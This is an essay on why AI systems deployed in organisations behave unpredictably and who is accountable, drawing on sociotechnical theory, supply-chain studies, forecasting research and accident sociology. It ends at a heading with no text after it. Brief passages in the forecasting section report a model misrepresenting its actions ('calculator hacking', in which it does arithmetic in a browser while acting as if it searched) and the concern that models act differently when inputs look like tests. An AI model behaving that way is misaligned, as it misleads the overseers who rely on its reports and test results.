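# AI unpredictability in organisations and who is responsible for it

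## Sociotechnical systems, deployment and accountability

Employers, hospitals, banks and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank job applicants, select welfare claims for investigation and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks such as writing software. These systems sometimes surprise both the people who build them and the people who deploy them. Some researchers argue that better engineering can make these surprises rarer, but that an AI system used in an organisation will always do some things nobody foresaw. If they are right, it is harder to decide who is responsible when a system causes harm, because ordinary ideas of blame and legal liability depend heavily on what a person could have foreseen.

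Four bodies of research address this question. Sociologists of accidents, who first studied nuclear plants and aircraft, ask whether an organisation that runs a complex technology can prevent every serious failure, or whether some failures come from how the parts fit together. Scholars in science and technology studies ask how "theories, methods, and materials are used in practice", a phrase Ruster quotes in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025). Researchers in information systems and management ask why software that passed its tests goes wrong, or becomes something different, once staff start using it. Philosophers of responsibility ask what a person must have known and controlled before others can fairly blame them.

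Much of this work treats the technology as one part of a sociotechnical system, in which people, technical artefacts and rules together produce an outcome that none of them explains alone. The idea is much older than AI and came from research on coal mining.

### From the coal face to the computer department

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising its pits but not getting the output it expected. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, examined how mechanisation had changed the work. Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social research centre in London, where Bamforth, a former miner, was training in industrial fieldwork. Before mechanisation, small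 groups had managed the whole cycle of getting coal. On the mechanised "longwall" faces, managers had split the cycle into single tasks, assigned each man one, and left supervisors to coordinate them.

The paper left out the discovery that had excited Trist and Bamforth. Thirty years later, in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recounted how Bamforth had returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, also had mechanised equipment but had organised themselves into groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Productivity was high and accidents were few. The regional coal board feared what would follow if such groups spread, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print.

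The cleanest comparison came later, in Durham, where the Tavistock researchers found self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men on a longwall face. They compared this face with one that had the same conditions and equipment and similar men, but the conventional division of labour. Output on the self-managed face was 25 per cent higher, at lower cost, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as frequent. The equipment could not account for the difference, since both faces used the same machines. Trist concluded that performance depends on how well the people and the equipment fit each other, and that an organisation which designs the equipment first and fits people to it afterwards has made a choice, even if unknowingly.

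Two coal faces are weak evidence that self-managing groups work better in general, and the people reporting the result were also promoting the method. In *Humanizing work in the digital age*, a history of the tradition, Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022) record complaints that much of its research lacked rigour, and the successes often failed to last. Tavistock researchers had introduced group working in four Indian weaving mills, but a follow-up in 1970 found it intact in one, decayed in two and gone from the fourth. These problems do not undermine the more modest claim that the same machine gives different results under different arrangements, and the Indian mills even support it.

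By the 1970s the machine was often a computer. Bostrom and Heinen (1977), in *MIS Problems and Failures*, applied the coal-mine idea to management information systems, the software firms use to run and monitor their operations. Such projects often failed. Bostrom and Heinen blamed bad designs, which they traced to the designers' assumptions about people and organisations, whereas the usual explanation was poor technology. They then took practitioners through the method step by step, using the redesign of a system for a large newspaper's circulation department.

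*Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations* (Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie, 2025) sorts the problems reported in 91 studies of AI under seven conditions that earlier work had identified as leading to failure. The conditions are that designers hold unexamined theories about users, take a narrow view of their own responsibilities, consider the software apart from its surroundings, aim at little besides efficiency, consult only some of the people the system will affect, treat development as an orderly process in a stable setting, and install the software without doing much to help the organisation change around it. The assumption of a stable setting is the most relevant to unpredictability. A model that is accurate at launch can become less accurate as the data change, and staff who have seen a long run of correct outputs stop checking them, so the fault can appear months after everyone has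 approved the system.

The sorting shows that the old headings are still useful. It does not show that the seven conditions cause the problems, because nobody tested that here. The headings are also so broad that bias alone appears under five of them.

### What AI adds to the mixture

A government agency uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Is the algorithm fair? Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, argue that nobody can answer by inspecting the algorithm alone. The answer also depends on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, on whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and on whether a citizen can appeal to someone independent. They list five kinds of element in such a system. The first three come from earlier philosophy of technology, the last two from van de Poel's own work on AI.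 The welfare office supplies an illustration of each:

- Technologies, such as the database of claims.
- Human agents: caseworkers, managers, claimants.
- Institutions, by which they mean social rules rather than organisations. Benefits law is one, and so is an office habit of never overruling the score.
- Artificial agents, which have no intentions but can adapt themselves in response to what they take in. The fraud model would be one.
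- Technical rules, which govern how artificial agents interact with each other and with other technologies, much as institutions govern dealings between people. An example is the code that fixes which records reach the model.

The reason for the two additions is that older sociotechnical systems learned only through their people, whereas in a system with AI, a technical part can do some of the adapting. In an older system, a clerk might notice that a form confused claimants, and somebody would redraw it. However, many AI models in use do not learn from the cases they handle. Their developer finishes training them before release and later replaces them with a new version. The developer then does the adapting on its own timetable, and the office may learn of it only when the outputs change.

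Such a component differs from ordinary software because no person writes the criterion it applies. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule, such as flagging every claim where declared income is below one figure and bank deposits are above another. Anyone who has the rule can work out what it will do with any claim, including claims nobody has yet made. For a machine-learning model, the developer writes a training procedure instead. The model starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable values. The procedure feeds it past claims that investigators have already marked as fraudulent or honest, compares its output with those marks, and adjusts the values until the two mostly agree.

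*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that this kind of training, on examples with known answers, ties a model to the structure of the data it learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, and the procedure strengthens those that earn a reward. Developers train today's large language models on enormous amounts of text, then add further rounds of both kinds of training. People find out what any of these models does mainly by running it and observing the results. They can never test every case it will meet, and unpredictability here means being unable to say, at the time of deployment, what a system will do in the untested cases.

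An AI agent can take actions, whereas some models only return a score or a paragraph. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop in which the software observes its surroundings, plans, uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, updates its memory, checks the outcome and repeats. How much an agent can do unsupervised depends on its action space, which is the set of actions its tools make possible, and its autonomy, which is how far it proceeds without further instruction. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) stresses that autonomy depends on how the agent is configured, not on its tools. A voice assistant such as Siri waits for its user at most steps, while a coding agent can complete many steps from a single request. An organisation that connects an agent to its payment system, or switches off a confirmation step, therefore changes what can go wrong without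 altering the model.

### Between the model and the person it affects

A model can help or harm people only once it is deployed, meaning put to work on real tasks with staff, data and procedures around it. Deployment usually involves several parties. In hiring, a data supplier provides the examples the model learns from. A developer trains the model and builds a product from it, perhaps on top of a larger model from another firm. The deployer is the employer that buys the product, sets its thresholds and fits it into a recruitment process. The user is the recruiter who reads the ranked list. The applicant may not know that any of this happened. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent.

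*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how each party in hiring controls part of the process but lacks information about other parts. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of the settings in which employers use them. Employers choose the vendor and the configuration but cannot inspect what they have bought. Applicants can complain, but they don't know how the system scored them. The paper's best example is a résumé parser, which turns a CV into structured data. The parser may show no bias when tested by itself, yet may contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. That discrimination cannot be attributed to any single component. The coal-mine case showed the same problem among work groups rather than firms.

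Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole pipeline even if all of them cooperated. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they reviewed literature and legal texts and did not take apart a working pipeline. Parties who pooled their components could at least run and test the assembled system. The obstacle they document best is that firms do not pool their components. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that individual suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, while the regulated organisation at the end of the chain is supposed to manage those risks. Some of the hidden information is as mundane as the system prompt, the standing instructions that each firm along the way can add to a language model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers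 and users will often not know what the others have added.

An AI supply chain can be as short as one general model and one set of specialised data, the simplest case in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). It can also be very long. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted about 9,700 organisations and the links between them from more than 13,000 public documents. Their search started from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around those firms and has less information on the employers and agencies further down the chain.

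"Developer" and "deployer" are best read as names for roles, since one firm can hold both. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. A firm can also change roles by modifying a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider, the Act's nearest term for developer.

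### Responsibility and accountability

With so many parties involved, it helps to distinguish responsibility from accountability, which everyday English treats as synonyms. Responsibility is the broader term. Calling an employer responsible for a bad hiring system may mean that the employer caused the outcome, had a duty to prevent it, or deserves blame for it, and these need not all be true together. Accountability is narrower, at least as Mark Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was trying to determine whether European Union bodies answered to anyone, and found the word used so loosely that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

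His remedy was to define accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The forum can then question the actor's account and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because only that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective at getting people redress. He also does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. A welfare agency is transparent if it publishes the code of its fraud model, and accountable if a claimant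 can take it before a tribunal that can demand reasons and overturn its decision.

The distinction between accountability and responsibility partly reflects English vocabulary. French, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability". Dutch comes close, as Bovens observes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007), with *verantwoording* (accountability) and *verantwoordelijkheid* (responsibility), though the two words share a root.

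Bovens's definition also applies to AI, although he was not writing about machines. An AI system cannot be the actor, because it can produce a log or even a fluent explanation of its output, but it owes nobody that explanation and has nothing at stake in the verdict. Somebody in the chain must therefore answer for the system, and this need not be the party most responsible in the wider sense. A data supplier whose mislabelled examples helped to cause a wrongful fraud accusation may never appear before any forum, while a minister may have to explain to parliament a failure they had no part in. Philosophers dispute whether some harms by AI leave a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. Organisations can be held accountable before that dispute is settled, because an organisation can owe an explanation for an outcome that no one in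 it could have foreseen.

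## What it means to call an AI system unpredictable

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines unpredictability as the inability to say at deployment what a system will do. This covers correct outputs as well as mistakes. Suppose a benefits office buys a model to find overpaid claims. The model finds thousands, nearly all of them for a pound or two, and investigators spend months recovering sums that are less than they cost to recover. Every flag is correct, but nobody foresaw that the overpayments it found would be so small. Taddeo and colleagues describe such outcomes as formally correct but unwanted, and argue that they could occur even if nobody had made an error in design or development.

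People often use "unpredictable" loosely for systems that are opaque, random, unreliable or changing. These properties often accompany unpredictability, but each can occur without it.

Unpredictability concerns foreseeing an output, whereas opacity concerns explaining it afterwards. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. One version sends every complaint to department four. Its workings are transparent and anyone can foresee its next output, but to predict which complaints it will misdirect, the office must work out where each one belongs, which is the job it bought the software to do. Conversely, a passenger who knows nothing about a self-driving car's software may still be able to predict that the car will struggle in fog.

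Random behaviour can still be predictable, at least in total. If the software picks one of the five departments at random, nobody can foresee where a given complaint will go, but over 10,000 complaints the office can expect about 2,000 correct choices, give or take 80. Zhou and colleagues define predictability as the chance that the best available forecaster correctly anticipates whether the system will be right. They score this version at only 0.20, which looks like a mistake, because a forecaster who always bets that the system will be wrong would be correct 80 per cent of the time.

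A system whose outputs are repeatable but hard to foresee causes more trouble in practice than the reverse. A model that its developer has stopped adjusting can give the same output for the same input every time and still surprise everyone on an input that nobody has tried. Language models also usually pick each next word with some deliberate randomness. Developers can switch this off, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, points out that the answers of commercial services still vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests on the server among the causes. Removing this variation would make the outputs repeatable, but no easier to foresee on a new input.

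Unpredictability is different from unreliability, which in everyday use means failing often. Software that always chose the wrong department would be useless but predictable. A self-driving system that completes 99.9 per cent of its journeys is much more reliable, but there may be no way to tell in advance which journeys will fail. Engineers sometimes use "reliability" more broadly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), for example, lists predictability as one dimension of reliability, alongside others such as consistency, robustness and safety.

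A system that changes over time is still predictable if the change follows a known pattern. An office whose fraud model loses two percentage points of accuracy every year can plan for the loss. Behaviour can also change without a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often OpenAI's ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways, and found that the rates often changed more while one model was in service than when the next model replaced it. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked for may explain only part of the change in rates.

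### Predicting success instead of behaviour

The complaint software always chooses department four, so its choice is predictable, but whether that choice will be right is not. Anyone who calls a system predictable therefore has to say which of its features they mean. Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers predict a few measurable outcomes, such as performance and safety, instead of trying to foresee a system's full behaviour. They call these outcomes validity indicators. Nobody can foresee every movement of a self-driving car's steering wheel, because other drivers and pedestrians affect it, but passengers only need to know whether they will arrive safely. For a system that writes speeches or draws illustrations, foreseeing the full output would defeat the purpose of using it.

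Their main example has six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, but differ in where they fail. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Systems C and D depend on both in a fairly simple way. The failures of systems E and F follow a much more complicated pattern, or none. An operator of system A can learn which roads to avoid, while an operator of system E knows that many journeys will go wrong but has little idea which.

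To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster of a given kind can achieve. In a simplified form, with $v$ equal to 1 if a journey $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, the definition is:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}(i) - v)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}(i)$ is the probability of success that a forecaster gives before the journey, and the squared gap between forecast and outcome is a standard measure, the Brier score. $F_b$ is the set of forecasters allowed, for example all simple formulas that use at most $b$ facts about the journey. Someone who knows only the average does best by forecasting 62.5 per cent every time, which gives an error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. For system A, knowing one fact about the road sharply reduces the error. For systems E and F, the error stays high even if the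 forecaster knows about both the bends and the fog.

The set $F_b$ makes unpredictability depend on the forecaster's means. A forecaster with twenty facts may be able to predict what a car will do when a forecaster with only two cannot. Some uncertainty, such as whether another driver will swerve, will remain for everyone, but much uncertainty comes from missing information or weak methods.

Good forecasts of when a mediocre system will fail can make it useful. Researchers trained a small separate model to predict which data-formatting tasks GPT-3 models, now long superseded, would get wrong. By refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

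The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the indicators beforehand. The office that recovered the tiny overpayments could have predicted its model's accuracy perfectly and still been just as surprised. Predictability is also of little value by itself, since a system that always fails is predictable. Zhou and colleagues accept that deployers must trade it off against performance.

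### How a steady average can hide a change

Organisations usually monitor averages, which can miss part of how a system behaves. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort 10,000 claims a month, and the model gets 2 per cent of them wrong on average. The office expects 200 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, so the total will fall between 172 and 228 in roughly 19 months out of 20.

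Then the supplier updates the model. The update makes no difference to most claims, but for one group of 200, say people who receive a foreign pension, the error rate rises from 2 to 12 per cent.

| | Claims | Expected errors before | Expected errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 200 | 4 | 24 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 196 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 220 |

For the people in the group, errors have become six times as common, but the manager sees a total of about 220 errors, well inside the normal range. A manager who investigates only when the total exceeds 228 would miss the change in about seven months out of ten. If errors come in clusters, as they do when one misread form affects many claims, the normal range is wider and the change is even harder to see.

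Anyone who counted errors for foreign pensioners separately would notice the change immediately, because 24 errors is about ten standard deviations above the usual 4. But the office would need a reason to count that group rather than any other. The monthly total was predictable before and after the update, but the office could learn almost nothing from that about the claims where the model had changed.

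### Unpredictable to whom, and for how long

"AI is unpredictable" can mean that nobody can yet forecast a system well, although better methods might make this possible. It can mean that a particular organisation cannot forecast it, although somebody else could. Or it can mean that nobody ever could, whatever their methods and information. Writers easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence and calls for a different response. Research on forecasting would help if current methods are poor, and sharing information would help if the organisation lacks what others know, but neither would help if prediction is impossible.

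The benefits office, for example, could not have foreseen the extra errors because it did not know what the update had changed. The supplier did know, and could have tested the old and new versions on the same claims, group by group, though it might not have thought to check foreign pensioners as a group.

People can also be bad at predicting how well a system they use themselves will perform. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked ordinary people to predict when an AI system would succeed. Participants judged the system as they would a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on an easy question and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, the score for answering "50 per cent" every time. A well-calibrated forecaster scored 0.15.

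### How well researchers can forecast AI systems

Work published in 2025 and 2026 shows that some kinds of forecast have become quite good. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that scores a language model together with a forecaster of its failures. It measures how many tasks the pair must reject to keep errors below a chosen limit. Unlike an ordinary accuracy benchmark, it rewards developers for building models whose mistakes others can anticipate.

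*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to forecast whether a language model will succeed on a single task. The researchers started from the observation that an average score is a poor guide to this. One model scored 90.5 per cent on one benchmark of "reasoning" and 13.3 per cent on another. They therefore rated some 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each question demands, and used the ratings to forecast whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly.

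The forecasts held up fairly well on kinds of task that the forecaster had not seen before. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the forecaster had assigned the higher chance of success to the right one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the research, reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but that figure appears to be the same ranking measure for one of the best cases, not the share of forecasts that came true. The models were also answering test questions, without tools and outside any organisation.

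Agents are harder to forecast. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web-research and customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, and afterwards the researchers asked it how confident it was. They distinguished two qualities that people often confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 70 per cent of the tasks where it reports 70 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

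Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the more open-ended web research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time, and many gave different results when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks, so small differences between models there mean little. Even so, the general pattern is awkward for organisations, because their estimates of how often an agent will fail have improved more than their ability to predict when it will fail.

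Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast the behaviour of whole models before release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then counted again in real use after the release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual test of troublesome prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

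One possible reason conventional tests forecast poorly is that they look like tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, its test results will mislead anyone who relies on them.

The size of a change was harder to predict than its direction. For the release of GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The biggest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of the large misses to differences between their test set-up and the live service,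 and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. It therefore seems that OpenAI can reduce this part of the unpredictability through better engineering.

Rare failures are harder to predict. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The method also relies on past conversations, so it can miss new uses that people find for a model's new abilities.

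Outsiders can also make forecasts, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average instead of 1.75. A deployer's forecasts would probably be even less accurate. The main study left out conversations from business accounts and from firms that build the models into their own software, so its error rates describe ChatGPT as consumers use it. An employer that connects the same model to its own files, with its own instructions, would need to run its own simulation, but before launch it has no past conversations to use.

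### The argument that prediction is impossible

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no person can ever precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

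The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that anyone who can predict a decision must be smart enough to make it. Someone with a copy of the system could run it on the same input and see its answer without being any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that this is observation, not prediction, and the paper cites the idea that people can't foresee what some complex programs will do without running them. The distinction hardly matters to an organisation if it can run the copy somewhere safe before the real system acts. Williams and colleagues did much the same with an unreleased model. A copy is less help with an agent that works for days in a changing environment, because nobody can give the copy events that haven't happened yet.

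The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns only exact actions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. They could also be confident that it would make only legal moves, which is the sort of thing a deployer most wants to know. Yampolskiy also concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but this follows only if some of the actions nobody can foresee will be harmful and nothing will prevent them.

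Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given kind of behaviour. The theorem does not rule out answering this question for one particular program, and a deployer only needs the answer for the program it is using.

The proof does not apply to a model that sorts benefit claims, because such a model is not smarter than every person. It can still surprise the office for more ordinary reasons, such as kinds of claim it was not tested on, or the staff, forms and other software around it. Whether these surprises can be eliminated depends on the organisation as much as on the model.

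## Arguments from accident research that surprises cannot be eliminated

Long before offices used machine learning, sociologists were asking whether organisations can prevent every surprise. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had overlooked warnings before each one. He called disasters failures of foresight, which implies that an organisation could in principle prevent them all by noticing and acting on warnings. Two later sociologists disagreed. Charles Perrow argued that in some systems small faults will combine in ways nobody could have foreseen. John Downer argued that engineers have to rely on assumptions they can never fully check, so a system can fail even though everyone did their job properly.

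### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) summarises his account of the accident. Moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed too, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve stuck, and a faulty indicator light showed the wrong position for it. None of these faults was remarkable, but together they led to a partial meltdown before the operators could work out what was happening.

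Perrow's general argument runs as follows:

1. Every large system has some small faults, such as stuck valves and blown fuses, and nobody can eliminate them all.
2. In a complex system, where many parts interact in ways that people did not plan or cannot see, small faults can combine into a serious failure. There are far too many possible combinations to check.
3. In a tightly coupled system, where parts affect each other quickly and automatically, a failure spreads before anyone can understand it and step in.
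4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore sometimes fail badly, however well people run it.

A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. If only one group of four in a billion could cause a disaster by failing together, the plant would still contain about 41 dangerous groups, and nobody could examine all 41 billion to find them. After an accident, engineers could fit a near-perfect valve where things went wrong, but they couldn't afford to make every other part as reliable.

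Complexity and tight coupling do not always go together. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if its sociology department collapsed, the physics department would carry on. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so one stoppage halts everything, but everyone can see where it began. Perrow thought nuclear plants and large aircraft had both properties.

By "normal" Perrow meant inevitable, not common. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl disaster to serious management failures instead. A normal accident also becomes more likely the longer and more widely people use a technology. If a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident each year, its risk over 40 years is only about 4 per cent, but 400 such plants would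 have about 16 accidents between them in that time. Perrow's conclusion therefore matters more to an industry or its regulator than to any single organisation.

### Which AI deployments meet both conditions

Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, arguing that many AI systems are complex because their operators cannot see how they work, and that some are more tightly coupled than a nuclear plant because they act so fast. Trading programs, for example, can react to each other before a person can intervene. Opacity also makes near misses hard to recognise, so an organisation may get few warnings before a serious failure.

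Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help. Monitoring software and automatic cut-outs are extra parts that can fail, and people who trust them may take more risks. Maas gives the example of the Patriot air defences that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War. The system misidentified the aircraft, and operators were used to trusting it.

Maas also names exceptions, such as biased software for sentencing offenders. The bias is a serious problem and could do harm for years, but it may never cause a normal accident because courts act slowly enough for someone to question an output or test many outputs for bias.

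The table below sorts some other examples by Perrow's two conditions. Only the trading programs meet both.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A model that sorts incoming post for clerks to check | A camera system that rejects faulty parts on an assembly line |
| Complex | A fraud score that caseworkers weigh against evidence from several agencies | Rival trading programs in one market |

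An organisation can make a system more tightly coupled without changing the model. Suppose the benefits office lets a high fraud score stop payments automatically, and the missed payment prompts the housing department's software to send an eviction warning. A wrong score can then cause harm in two departments before a caseworker opens the file. AI agents make such connections easier to create, since one agent may be able to read messages, change records and send payments. Decentralising a system reduces coupling but, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out, it also increases complexity, while centralising does the reverse.

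Maas's argument is weakest where it treats an opaque model as a complex system. Perrow was concerned with interactions among the many parts of a plant, and an opaque model that does one isolated job may have few such interactions. Maas also argues by analogy rather than from accident counts, so the suggestion that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power is still a hypothesis.

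### Downer and Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, disappeared through the hole and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane. The cause was metal fatigue in a single structure, not a combination of small faults. Downer argues that proper tests and inspections could not have prevented the accident, although according to Perrow's theory they should have.

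Engineers had two reasons to think such an accident impossible. They knew that flaws in some early 737s led to cracks in the skin, but they believed the cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. If the skin did rupture, they expected the metal straps that divided it into ten-inch squares to stop the tear, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long.

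Boeing had tested the fuselage thoroughly. Its engineers tested the straps by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, because they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. The skin flapped open as intended. They tested for fatigue by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as they expected an aircraft to fly, and no major cracks appeared.

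However, the fuselage in the fatigue test was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its life in warm, salty air. The glue between its aluminium sheets had failed in places, and salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put stress on the rivets. Cracks almost too small to see formed along a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one tear longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

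The tests had not revealed the mistake because the engineers had based them on the same beliefs as the aircraft's design. They thought fatigue depended on the number of flights, so they reproduced the flights and left out age, salt and bad glue.

Better tests would reduce this problem but not remove it, as Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. A test is a reliable guide to the real world only if it includes everything that matters. Endlessly many things might matter, and testers can control only some of them, so they need a theory about which to include. They can test that theory, but any such test relies on further assumptions. Eventually they have to rely on a belief they have good reason to hold but have not checked. If it is false and the system fails as a result, Downer calls the failure an epistemic accident.

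Engineers can never be certain, but it doesn't follow that any of their well-founded beliefs are false. Still, they hold thousands of such beliefs about any new technology, and it would be extraordinary if all of them were true. Downer therefore has a good case that epistemic accidents happen, but not for any particular view of how often they do.

It is debatable whether Flight 243 was one of them. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, but the airline replied that it had followed the regulator's rules. Downer accepts that some readers will prefer a conventional explanation, and says his thesis does not depend on the case. His discussion of the Fukushima nuclear accident raises a related difficulty, which is that a belief can be reasonable when engineers adopt it but careless to rely on a few decades later. The plant's flood defences reflected the best seismology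 available when engineers designed them, but arguably not the best available when the tsunami came in 2011.

### The same problem in machine learning

Developers of machine-learning systems rely on similar assumptions. A fraud model learns from investigators' past verdicts, and any fraud they missed is recorded as an honest claim. The developer usually tests the model on other claims from the same records, which contain the same mistakes, so a model that misses the same frauds as the investigators will score well. Like Boeing's engineers, the developer has built an assumption, in this case that the verdicts were correct, into the test that was supposed to check it.

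Boeing's engineers could at least write down what they believed about cracks, but a machine learning model relies on patterns that no engineer chose and perhaps none knows about. In 2016 researchers trained a program to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The pictures of criminals came from the police, while the others were ordinary photographs in which people often smiled. Critics concluded that the program had mostly learned to detect smiles, which it could do without anyone on the project believing that criminals don't smile.

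It is no longer accurate to say, as a safety researcher could in 2022, that AI is good only at narrow, repetitive tasks and has no common sense, and that people will therefore have to keep handling unfamiliar situations. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how a general-purpose model had converted the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The model took less than two weeks to do a task that a group of mathematicians had been working on since 2024.

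The argument about assumptions still applies to more capable models, because it concerns the limits of tests rather than weaknesses in the model. Greater ability may make the problem worse, since people will give a more capable system a wider range of work, in conditions that nobody thought to test. In OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour, most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service.

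### Learning from failure, and blame

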